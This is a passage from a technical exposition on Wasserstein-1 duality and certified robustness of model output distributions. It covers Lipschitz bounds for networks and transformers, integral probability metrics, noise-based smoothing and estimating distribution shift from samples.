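For example, the edit that turns P into B moves a fifth of the sand from 2 to 10. Suppose a carrier pays 2 per unit of sand loaded at 2, would pay 8 per unit loaded at 10, and collects 1 per unit unloaded at 2 and 7 per unit unloaded at 10. The carrier's income is $-2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 7 = 0.2$. The c-transform raises the unloading fees to 2 and 8, which raises the income to 1.2. Raising both prices at 10 from 8 to 10 gives the price list $f(y) = y$, under which the carrier earns 1.6. This equals W1, so the carrier can't earn more under any permitted price list.

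### Infinitely many outcomes

The linear programming theorem covers only finite problems. For compact sets of outcomes, Peyré replaces it with a geometric argument. Non-negative mass can be assigned to pairs of outcomes with any row and column totals. The points that combine an assignment's totals with any number at least as large as its cost form a closed convex cone. If $t$ is less than $W_1(\mu,\nu)$, the point $(\mu, \nu, t)$ is outside the cone, so a hyperplane separates it from the cone. The hyperplane's coefficients yield two price functions that satisfy the dual constraint and have a dual value greater than $t$.

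On a compact space, some 1-Lipschitz test function attains the supremum. Shifting each 1-Lipschitz function by a constant so that it is zero at a chosen outcome does not change the difference in averages. The Arzelà-Ascoli theorem then ensures that any sequence of these shifted functions, including one whose differences in averages approach the supremum, has a subsequence that converges uniformly to a 1-Lipschitz function. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) uses this fact to write the theorem with a maximum instead of a supremum.

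For unbounded outcomes, the proof still relies mostly on the finite case. Ok and Weaver approximate a distribution by cutting the space into small cells, moving the mass in finitely many cells to one point each, and sending the rest to a fixed outcome. If the first moment is finite, the average distance moved can be made smaller than any $\delta > 0$. We then apply the finite theorem to the approximations of $\mu$ and $\nu$, and extend the witness $f$ to every outcome by $f(y) = \min_i [f(y_i) + d(y_i, y)]$, which keeps it 1-Lipschitz. Each approximation changes both $W_1$ and the average of $f$ by at most $\delta$, so the difference in the averages of $f$ under the true $\mu$ and $\nu$ is within $4\delta$ of $W_1(\mu,\nu)$.

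### Certifying the exact value

The test function $f(y) = y$ is 1-Lipschitz for severity scores. Its average is 2 under P and 3.6 under both B and C, so W1 from P is at least 1.6 in both cases. The plans that turn P into B and into C each move mass an average distance of exactly 1.6, so W1 is also at most 1.6. Anyone can use the plan and the test function to verify this value with a few multiplications, without trusting the software that found them.

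If the two numbers disagree, their gap has an exact formula:

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}d_{ij} - \big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\big) = \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\Big[d_{ij} - \big(f(y_j) - f(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

No term on the right is negative. The gap is zero only if $f$ rises by the full distance along every move in the plan, a condition called complementary slackness. For example, the less efficient plan for turning A into B, which moves 0.2 from 3 to 2 and another 0.2 from 2 to 10, has a transport cost of 1.8, but $f(y) = y$ gives 1.4. The move from 2 to 10 contributes nothing to the gap. The move from 3 to 2 has length 1 while $f$ falls by 1, so it contributes $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. This is the whole gap, and also the amount by which moving 0.2 directly from 3 to 10 would reduce the transport cost.

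The right witness depends on the pair of distributions. If an attack makes the model return 1 or 3 with equal probability instead of always 2, then $f(y) = y$ has the same average before and after and detects nothing. But $f(y) = |y - 2|$ has an average of 0 before and 1 after, which matches the W1 of 1. On a line there is a recipe for finding a witness. If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distribution functions of $\mu$ and $\nu$, integration by parts gives

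$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f'(t)\,\big(F(t) - G(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The slope $f'(t)$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. The integral is largest when the slope is $1$ where $F$ is above $G$ and $-1$ where it is below $G$, which makes the integral equal to the area between the two curves. The slope of the witness also shows which way the attack has pushed probability at each point on the scale.

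The dual can also be easier to compute. If severity scores have one decimal place, there are 101 possible scores, so a transport plan has 10,201 unknowns, while a test function has only 101. The Lipschitz condition has to hold for all 5,050 pairs of scores, but Peyré and Cuturi point out that on a line it is enough to check the 100 pairs of neighbouring points. The same shortcut works when the ground metric is the shortest path through a network of related labels, because a function that satisfies the condition on every link satisfies it along every path. Images usually have no such shortcut, so some researchers search for a witness by training neural networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) do in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*.

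### The change in average is at most L times W1

Suppose a user computes a loss, cost or utility $\ell$ from a model's output, and $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Then $\ell/L$ is 1-Lipschitz, and the theorem gives

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim m(x+\tau)}[\ell(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim m(x)}[\ell(Y)]\,\Big| \;\le\; L \cdot W_1\big(m(x),\, m(x+\tau)\big).$$

Kuhn and colleagues use this inequality to limit the harm from estimating a data distribution imperfectly, and the argument is identical for output distributions.

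If a model is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-robust with respect to W1, no perturbation within the budget $\alpha$ changes the average of an $L$-Lipschitz function $\ell$ by more than $L\varepsilon$. Conversely, if no permitted perturbation changes the average of any 1-Lipschitz function by more than $\varepsilon$, the model is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-robust with respect to W1. The guarantee therefore covers every Lipschitz function a user might choose, even if the developer doesn't know which one.

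Suppose responding to an incident costs \$400 per severity point up to a score of 5 and \$1,000 for each point above that. $L$ is the steepest slope of this function, \$1,000 per point. An incident that scores 2 costs \$800, and one that scores 10 costs \$7,000.

| Shift from P | W1 | Bound on the change in average cost | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | \$200 | \$80 |
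| B: 10 with probability 0.2 | 1.6 | \$1,600 | \$1,240 |
| C: always 3.6 | 1.6 | \$1,600 | \$640 |

The bound is loose here because every shift crosses the part of the scale where each point costs less. It is tightest for B, where most of the movement is above 5. Yet no constant smaller than $L$ works for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, because $L$ times a witness reaches the bound exactly. For example, if every point cost \$1,000, both B and C would raise the average cost by \$1,600. Peyré makes the same distinction for worst-case losses, where the bound is sharp over all Lipschitz losses together but not necessarily for one fixed loss. Someone who knows the cost function and both distributions can compute the two averages directly. The W1 bound is useful when the function is unknown or there are too many functions to check.

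How restrictive is it to assume a Lipschitz utility? In expected utility theory, a person ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility. Suppose a user's utility has Lipschitz constant $L$, and its average is higher under prospect $p$ than under $q$ by some amount $\delta > 0$. Now replace $p$ by another prospect $p'$ with probability $\lambda$, and replace $q$ by $q'$ with the same probability. The replacements can shift the comparison against $p$ by at most $\lambda L\, W_1(p', q')$, so the user still prefers the first option if this is less than $(1-\lambda)\delta$. With $K = \delta/L$, that condition is

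$$\lambda < \frac{K}{K + W_1(p', q')}.$$

Ok and Weaver proved a converse. Suppose a person's preferences always survive replacements up to some limit of this form, and mixing the same third prospect into both options never changes their ranking. Then a Lipschitz utility function represents those preferences, or a set of such functions if the person cannot rank every pair. Many ordinary preferences qualify, but not those of a user who first minimizes the probability of a 10 and considers other scores only to break ties. For this user, an arbitrarily small chance of a 10 can reverse a preference, so no positive $K$ works.

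### Other classes of test functions

W1 belongs to a family called integral probability metrics. Each member comes from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions:

$$D_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\,\big|.$$

A larger class of test functions gives a distance at least as large, so its guarantee covers more uses of the output. The table applies four classes to the severity scores.

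| Test functions allowed | Distance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz | W1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1 | Bounded-Lipschitz | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Unit ball of a Gaussian kernel of width 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

For total variation, the best test function is 1 on the outcomes that gained probability and 0 elsewhere. It can jump between neighbouring outcomes, so small moves count in full, but its values stay between 0 and 1, so long moves count no more than short ones. Total variation is also an f-divergence, which is unusual for a distance in this family. KL divergence has a test-function formula too, but it subtracts the average of $e^f - 1$ instead of the average of $f$, so it is not a difference between two averages of the same function.

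The bounded-Lipschitz distance limits both the slope and the range of the test function. Sand that moves from 2 to 10 counts as moving only 2, because $f$ cannot rise by more than that. The distance is therefore finite even for the model with an infinite average damage estimate. Peyré calls this version the flat norm and reserves the name "bounded-Lipschitz" for the version whose test functions have a Lipschitz constant and largest absolute value that add up to at most 1. The two versions differ by at most a factor of 2.

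Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel $k(y, y')$, a measure of similarity between outcomes. The Gaussian kernel in the table is $e^{-(y-y')^2/2}$. Its test functions are weighted sums of bumps, $f(y) = \sum_i a_i\, k(y_i, y)$, and limits of such sums. The class contains those with norm at most 1, where the squared norm of a sum is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(y_i, y_j)$. With this class the supremum has a closed form that requires no search:

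$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $\nu$, also independent of $X$ and $X'$. For the shift from P to B this gives $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.2^2 \times 2 \times (1 - e^{-32})$, so MMD is about 0.28. Moving the 10 out to 1,000 would leave it practically unchanged, because a kernel of width 1 treats all distant scores as equally dissimilar. A poorly chosen kernel can also miss a change entirely. With $k(y, y') = yy'$, MMD is just the difference between the two average scores, so it is zero when a model that always returned 2 starts returning 1 or 3 with equal probability.

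The choice among these distances should depend on how people use the outputs. Total variation suits costs that are bounded but jump at a threshold, such as a fixed charge for each alarm. W1 suits costs that are Lipschitz but unbounded, such as a staffing budget proportional to a score with no upper limit. A cost that rises gradually and then levels off at a cap is both bounded and Lipschitz, so any bound on the bounded-Lipschitz distance is enough to limit the change in its expected value.

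### Why W2 has no equally simple reading

$W_2$ also has a dual with two functions:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{u,v}\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] + \mathbb{E}_\nu[v] \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(x) + v(y) \le d(x,y)^2 .$$

The carrier's story also applies when the owner's cost is squared distance, but the step to a single price list fails because squared distance violates the triangle inequality. A move of length 2 costs 4, but two moves of length 1 cost only 2 in total. A single price list $f$ would have to satisfy $f(y) - f(x) \le |x - y|^2$ for all $x$ and $y$. Splitting a stretch of length $D$ into $n$ equal steps limits the price difference across it to $n(D/n)^2 = D^2/n$. This limit goes to zero as $n$ grows, so on a continuous scale the price would have to be the same everywhere and the carrier would earn nothing.

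The two functions in the dual problem for $W_2$ have to stay separate, although they are closely related. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, Peyré shows that an optimal pair has the form $u(x) = \tfrac12|x|^2 - \varphi(x)$ and $v(y) = \tfrac12|y|^2 - \varphi^*(y)$, where $\varphi$ is convex and $\varphi^*(y) = \sup_x [\langle x, y\rangle - \varphi(x)]$ is its Legendre transform. $W_2$ is therefore not the largest change in the average of any single function from a fixed class, and a user cannot read it directly as a limit on costs.

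Because $W_1 \le W_2$, if $W_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the average of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by at most $L\varepsilon$, just as it would if $W_1$ were at most $\varepsilon$. A bound on $W_1$ limits $W_2$ less tightly. Suppose an attack moves a probability of 0.01 from a score of 0 to a score of 10. Then $W_1$ is 0.1, so the average of a 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most 0.1, but $W_2$ is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 100} = 1$. This is the largest $W_2$ possible for that $W_1$ on a scale of length 10, where Peyré's comparison of Wasserstein distances gives $W_2^2 \le 10\,W_1$.

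## Proving that a small input change causes a small output shift

Measuring W1 for a few edits does not show how much other edits would shift the output, so a guarantee for every perturbation within the budget needs a proof. The simplest proof starts by separating a model's randomness from its input. We can write each answer as $G(x, z)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a random draw from a distribution that does not depend on $x$. Any model that runs on a computer has this form, with $z$ as the list of random numbers that the program uses.

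### Using the same noise for both inputs

Suppose we draw $z$ once and use it for both the clean input $x$ and the attacked input $x'$. Taken alone, $G(x,z)$ has distribution $m(x)$ and $G(x',z)$ has distribution $m(x')$, so the pair is a coupling of the two. W1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so

$$W_1\big(m(x), m(x')\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[d\big(G(x,z),\, G(x',z)\big)\big].$$

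If $G$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$ in $x$ for every $z$, the right-hand side is at most $K\|x - x'\|$. A perturbation of size $\alpha$ then shifts the output distribution by at most $K\alpha$.

*Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) derives the same bound through duality. When $z$ is Gaussian, it can be arbitrarily large, so there may be no finite $K$ that works for every $z$. The paper therefore cuts off large values of $z$, which adds a small constant to the bound. Moving the cutoff further out shrinks the constant but may increase $K$.

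The average over $z$ is often finite even when $K$ is not. Take $G(x,z) = xz$, where $x$ is a number and $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Changing $x$ by 0.1 changes the output by $0.1|z|$, which has no upper limit. But $|z|$ averages 0.80, so W1 is at most 0.08.

The same example shows how loose the bound can be. Changing $x$ from 1 to −1 flips the sign of every output, so the average distance under shared noise is 1.6. But the output distribution stays the same bell curve, so W1 is zero.

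Averaging over $z$ also works for models that choose among discrete answers. Suppose a model scores an incident 10 if $z$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below $p(x)$, and 2 otherwise. Even a tiny change from $x$ to $x'$ can make the score jump by 8, but only if $z$ falls between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$. This happens for a fraction $|p(x) - p(x')|$ of draws, so W1 is $8\,|p(x) - p(x')|$, which is small if $p$ changes gradually.

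A language model makes such a choice at every token. It computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $s_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the total variation between the old and new token distributions is at most $\delta/2$. To prove this, suppose each logit $s_i$ changes by $u_i$ in total, at a constant rate over one unit of time. Each $p_i$ then changes at the rate $p_i(u_i - \bar u)$, where $\bar u = \sum_j p_j u_j$. The absolute values of these rates sum to the $p$-weighted average distance of the $u_i$ from their mean $\bar u$, which is at most $\delta$ because every $u_i$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The absolute changes in the $p_i$ therefore sum to at most $\delta$, and total variation is half that sum.

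Suppose the limit on the logits holds after every possible beginning of an answer. We can then couple the two runs so that, as long as their earlier tokens match, the next token differs with probability at most $\delta/2$. For answers of $T$ tokens, the total variation between the two distributions over whole answers is therefore at most $T\delta/2$. Multiplying this by the largest distance between two answers gives a bound on W1. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on total variation reaches 1 at 200 tokens, and it is uninformative from there on because total variation can never exceed 1.

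Some models, such as frozen encoders, have no randomness. A frozen encoder is a network with fixed weights that turns an image or a text into a vector, called its representation. As with a deterministic temperature forecast, W1 is the distance between the two outputs, $d(f(x), f(x+\tau))$, so optimal transport adds nothing beyond this ordinary distance.

### Multiplying constants through the layers

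Bounding the shift now comes down to bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. A network applies a sequence of layers $f_1, \dots, f_H$, and a change in the input grows at each layer by at most that layer's constant. So

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_H \circ \cdots \circ f_1) \;\le\; \prod_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Lip}(f_h).$$

Each factor is usually easy to find. A layer that computes $Wx + b$ has a Lipschitz constant equal to the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

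*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, explains that the product of the layers' constants is typically far too large a bound. A change grows by that factor only if every layer stretches it by the maximum, but the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For 20 such pairs the product is about $10^{12}$, while the true constant is still 1. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network.

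An alternative is to build the network from layers with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so that the product of the constants is also at most 1. These layers can use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$, so training can adjust $\theta$ freely and the weight matrix stays orthogonal.

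For a classifier that returns the label with the highest score, a known constant $L$ yields a guarantee from a single run. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, no perturbation with Euclidean length below

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the label. The $\sqrt2$ is there because the difference between two scores can change by up to $\sqrt2$ times as much as the whole vector of scores. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.7, the radius is about 0.5. Inside it the output distribution over labels does not move at all, so its W1 shift is zero. Brau and colleagues stress that this certifies stability and not correctness.

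A small Lipschitz constant doesn't show that a model is robust unless we also know the scale of its scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both $L$ and $M$ by 1,000, which leaves the radius unchanged. If the model instead samples its answer from a softmax of the scores, the same division makes its output more stable, but only because it makes all the answers almost equally likely.

A fairer comparison holds accuracy fixed. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers that both labelled about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as adversarial attacks grew stronger.

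### Transformers and long inputs

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound because their self-attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of token vectors, so the larger the vectors are, the more a small change in them can change the weights. In practice, normalization layers keep the vectors within some radius $R$, and within that radius self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

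Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how this constant depends on the number of tokens $N$. For a layer with one attention head, they proved that

$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4N+1) + N},$$

where $A$ is the matrix that determines the attention weights, $V$ is the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value. The bound grows like $\sqrt N$. The reason is that many tokens may all attend to a single one. If that token's vector moves by $\delta$, about $N$ output vectors can each move by about $\delta$, and the Euclidean length of all those changes together is about $\sqrt N\,\delta$.

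They also proved that the worst case does grow this fast, up to sequence lengths far beyond any in use. On real text, in passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, the local Lipschitz constants of attention layers in the language model BERT grew more slowly, roughly like $N^{1/4}$. On inputs that Castin and colleagues designed to be difficult, the constants grew like $\sqrt N$. In a trained GPT-2, growth on real text could exceed $\sqrt N$, apparently because the size of its token vectors varied with the length of the passage.

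The Lipschitz bound for a whole transformer is a product of bounds for its layers. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) applies the attention bound to a transformer with $H$ layers, each of which contributes a factor of the form $(1 + L_{\text{attention}})(1 + L_{\text{feed-forward}})$. The ones come from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Because each attention constant is of order $\sqrt N$, the product is of order $N^{H/2}$. For 12 layers this is $N^6$, so doubling the length of the prompt multiplies the bound by 64, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens contributes a factor of $10^{18}$ before any other constants. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer argument to prove that a language model's embedding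 of its context is Lipschitz when the inputs are bounded. A finite constant is enough for some theorems, but one as large as $10^{18}$ cannot certify a useful perturbation budget.

Several groups have tried redesigning the transformer. One redesign replaces the products in attention with squared distances between token vectors. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting Lipschitz bound no longer depends on the size of the vectors, though it still depends on the number of tokens.

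Newhouse and colleagues went further and limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalization, rescaled attention, and replaced the usual residual connection $x + \text{block}(x)$, which can double the constant at every layer, with a weighted average of $x$ and $\text{block}(x)$. A small model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Larger models, with 145 million parameters and trained on web text, had to give up much more:

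| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| None (baseline) | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also trained on four times as much text as the others. A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be useful in practice, but the model is probably much more stable than the bound suggests. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is loose.

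*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) offers some encouragement by proving a universal approximation theorem for transformers that are Lipschitz by construction. The theorem holds for any number of tokens, but it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The largest certified models so far, the image classifiers in *LipNeXt* (2026), have billions of parameters but don't use attention. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

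### When the correct answer is a distribution

A smaller Lipschitz constant is not always better when the correct answer is itself a distribution that should change with the input. In an inverse problem, we have an indirect, noisy measurement $x$ of an unknown quantity, such as a scanner's readings of a patient's organs. Many values of the unknown may fit the same readings. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior distribution $q(x)$, the probability of each possible value given the measurement. Altekrüger and colleagues study generators trained so that the output distribution $m(x)$ matches $q(x)$.

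The posterior has its own Lipschitz constant. Björn Sprungk showed that the posteriors $q(x)$ and $q(x')$ satisfy $W_1(q(x), q(x')) \le C\|x-x'\|$ for measurements $x$ and $x'$ of limited size, as long as the logarithm of the likelihood changes gradually with the measurement. Gaussian measurement noise meets this condition for typical problems.

For example, suppose the unknown is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the measurement $x$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The posterior probability of 1 is then $1/(1 + e^{-8x})$. Its slope at $x=0$ is 2, and the two possible values of the unknown are 2 apart, so $C = 4$. Moving the measurement from −0.01 to 0.01 shifts the posterior by only 0.08 in W1, but an estimator that returns the most probable value jumps from −1 to 1. Altekrüger and colleagues use a similar example to argue for reporting the whole posterior.

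A generator whose Lipschitz constant makes it more stable than the true posterior must be inaccurate at some measurements. In this example, the posterior shifts by 1.93 when the measurement changes from −0.5 to 0.5. A generator with Lipschitz constant 1 can shift by at most 1, so by the triangle inequality its errors at the two measurements add up to at least 0.93.

Training has a further limitation, because it controls the error only on average:

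$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[W_1(q(x), m(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error, not the largest shift an adversary can cause. A small average error alone does not guarantee a good answer for a particular patient, because that patient's exact measurement has probability zero on a continuous scale. Altekrüger and colleagues obtain a guarantee for individual measurements by using the two Lipschitz constants, $K$ for the generator and $C$ for the posterior.

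Let the measurement have $n$ coordinates, let $a$ be the probability density at $x$, and let $b$ be the steepest slope of the density anywhere. Within a radius $r \le a/(2b)$ of $x$, the density is at least $a/2$. The ball of that radius therefore has probability at least $S_n r^n a/2$, where $S_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the error were above $2\varepsilon/(S_n r^n a)$ everywhere in the ball, the overall average would exceed $\varepsilon$. So at least one measurement in the ball has an error no larger than that. Moving from there to $x$ changes the model's output by at most $Kr$ and the posterior by at most $Cr$, which gives

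$$W_1\big(q(x), m(x)\big) \;\le\; (K + C)\,r + \frac{2\varepsilon}{S_n r^n a}.$$

A small ball keeps the first term small but makes the second large because few measurements fall inside it. Choosing $r = \varepsilon^{1/(n+1)}\,a/(2b)$ makes both terms proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(n+1)}$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1.

This rate deteriorates quickly as the number of coordinates in each measurement grows. With an average error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor $\varepsilon^{1/(n+1)}$ is 0.1 for $n = 1$ and about 0.66 for $n = 10$. Reducing the factor to 0.1 for $n = 10$ would take an average error of $10^{-11}$. For a 32-by-32 grey image, which has 1,024 coordinates, the factor is 0.996 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so reducing the average error from 1 to 0.01 improves the guarantee by less than half a percent.

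The guarantee is also weaker for improbable measurements. With this choice of $r$, the second term is proportional to $1/a^{n+1}$, so halving the density $a$ multiplies the term by 2,048 when $n=10$. A better choice of $r$ reduces the dependence to $a^{-1/(n+1)}$, but it works only when $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold proportional to $a^{n+2}$, which is tiny for improbable measurements. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which Hong, Park and Chun found that some generators of this kind became unstable on measurements unlike their training data.

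The same argument limits what an adversary can do. If the adversary changes the measurement by $\tau$, with $\|\tau\| \le \alpha$, then

$$W_1\big(q(x), m(x+\tau)\big) \;\le\; C\alpha + W_1\big(q(x+\tau), m(x+\tau)\big).$$

The last term is the model's error at the attacked measurement, which the previous bound controls. This error is small for a well-trained model, so the attack does little more harm than it would to a perfect Bayesian reasoner given the same false measurement. This result is stronger than the shared-noise bound $K\alpha$ because it compares the attacked answer with the correct one, not just with the model's earlier answer. However, the bound now depends on the density at $x + \tau$, and an adversary can look for perturbations that make the measurement improbable.

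Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the worst case and may be impractical when the constants are large. Their one experiment used a two-dimensional problem whose posterior they could calculate exactly. The average W1 error fell with the training loss, which supports the assumption of a small $\varepsilon$ but does not test how tight the pointwise bound is.

### Adding noise to the input

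Pinot and colleagues avoid the network's Lipschitz constant altogether by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel before the classifier receives the picture. The clean and attacked pictures then become two Gaussian distributions with centres $\|\tau\|$ apart. The event that best separates them is that the noisy picture lies closer to $x$ than to $x+\tau$. This has probability $\Phi(\|\tau\|/2\sigma)$ under the first distribution and $1-\Phi(\|\tau\|/2\sigma)$ under the second, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The total variation is the difference:

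$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\|\tau\|}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1.$$

By the data-processing inequality, a budget of $\alpha$ therefore shifts the distribution over labels by at most $2\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma) - 1$ in total variation.

This bounds the damage to accuracy directly. "The answer is wrong" is an event, so its probability at any input can rise by at most the total variation. Averaging over the data gives

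$$R^{\text{adv}}(m;\alpha) \;\le\; R(m) + 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1.$$

In 2021, Pinot and colleagues reported over 82% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as in their theory, a perturbation of this length can change all 3,072 values in a picture by about 0.009 each, or roughly one step on an 8-bit scale. They considered the guarantees insufficient for larger perturbations. Adding more noise makes guaranteed accuracy fall more slowly as perturbations grow, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

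A related guarantee covers a classifier that returns the most probable label instead of sampling one. If the top label's probability exceeds the next one's by more than twice the total variation bound, no permitted perturbation can change the top label. Pinot and colleagues point out that the same principle underlies randomized smoothing, a widely studied defence that classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.

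Noise does nothing comparable for W1 between the two noisy inputs. Giving both the same noise shows that W1 is at most $\|\tau\|$. The test function that measures position along the direction of $\tau$ is 1-Lipschitz, and its average changes by exactly $\|\tau\|$, so W1 is also at least $\|\tau\|$. For a perturbation of length 0.5:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
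| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

With $\sigma = 5$, someone who sees a single noisy input can barely tell whether an attack took place. But the noise cancels out over many draws, so the average input still moves by 0.5. The same applies to noise added to a model's answers. If an attack raises every severity score by 1.6, random noise makes the attack harder to detect in any one report, but the average score still rises by 1.6.

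Noise on the input can nevertheless limit W1 between the outputs, if the outputs have a limited range. W1 is at most the largest distance between two outcomes, $d_{\max}$, times the total variation. Since $2\Phi(t) - 1 \le 2t/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for $t \ge 0$, the output distribution satisfies

$$W_1\big(m(x), m(x+\tau)\big) \;\le\; \frac{d_{\max}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\|\tau\|.$$

For severity scores between 0 and 10 and noise with $\sigma = 1$, this is a Lipschitz constant of about 4 points per unit of input change. This bound holds for any network, even one whose own Lipschitz bound is $10^{264}$.

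## Estimating the shift from samples

A proved bound as large as $10^{264}$ is too loose to show how far a model's answers actually move. Testers can instead perturb the input, sample the model's answers and estimate W1 from the samples. With finitely many samples, this estimate overstates the shift on average. A separate error arises if the search for perturbations is incomplete, which makes the worst shift look too small.

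### From answers to a number

The measurement has four steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the clean input $x$ and $n$ answers to a perturbed input $x+\tau$.
2. Compute the distance between every clean answer and every perturbed answer under the ground metric.
3. Find the cheapest transport plan between the two samples, giving each answer probability $1/n$.
4. Repeat this for other perturbations within the budget and report the largest result.

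When the two samples are the same size, at least one optimal transport plan pairs each clean answer with exactly one perturbed answer. If the answers are numerical scores, we can find such a pairing by sorting both samples and matching them in order. Suppose five clean queries return 2, 2, 3, 2 and 5, and five perturbed queries return 2, 4, 3, 6 and 2. The sorted lists are 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 3, 4, 6. The paired scores differ by 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is the mean difference, 3/5 = 0.6.

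Images and other vectors have no such order, so a solver has to search for the pairs. The classical algorithms take on the order of $n^3$ steps (Galichon and Henry, 2026, *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*), so ten times as many answers take about 1,000 times as long. Galichon and Henry also describe the network simplex algorithm, which starts from any valid plan and sets loading and unloading fees that add up to the cost of each route in use. If the fees for an unused route add up to more than its cost, the algorithm moves mass onto that route and adjusts the others to keep the totals right. When no such route remains, the plan is optimal.

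### Sinkhorn and sliced distances

Entropic regularization makes the problem easier by penalizing plans that are far from the independent pairing $\mu\otimes\nu$:

$$W_{1,\eta}(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d_{ij} + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu\otimes\nu)\Big].$$

The best plan now has the form $\pi_{ij} = a_i\, b_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/\eta}$. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors $a_i$ and $b_j$ by rescaling the rows to the right totals, then the columns, and repeating until both are right. Each pass takes about $n^2$ operations, but a smaller $\eta$ needs more passes.

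The penalty spreads mass over many routes, so even the distance from a distribution to itself is usually positive. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

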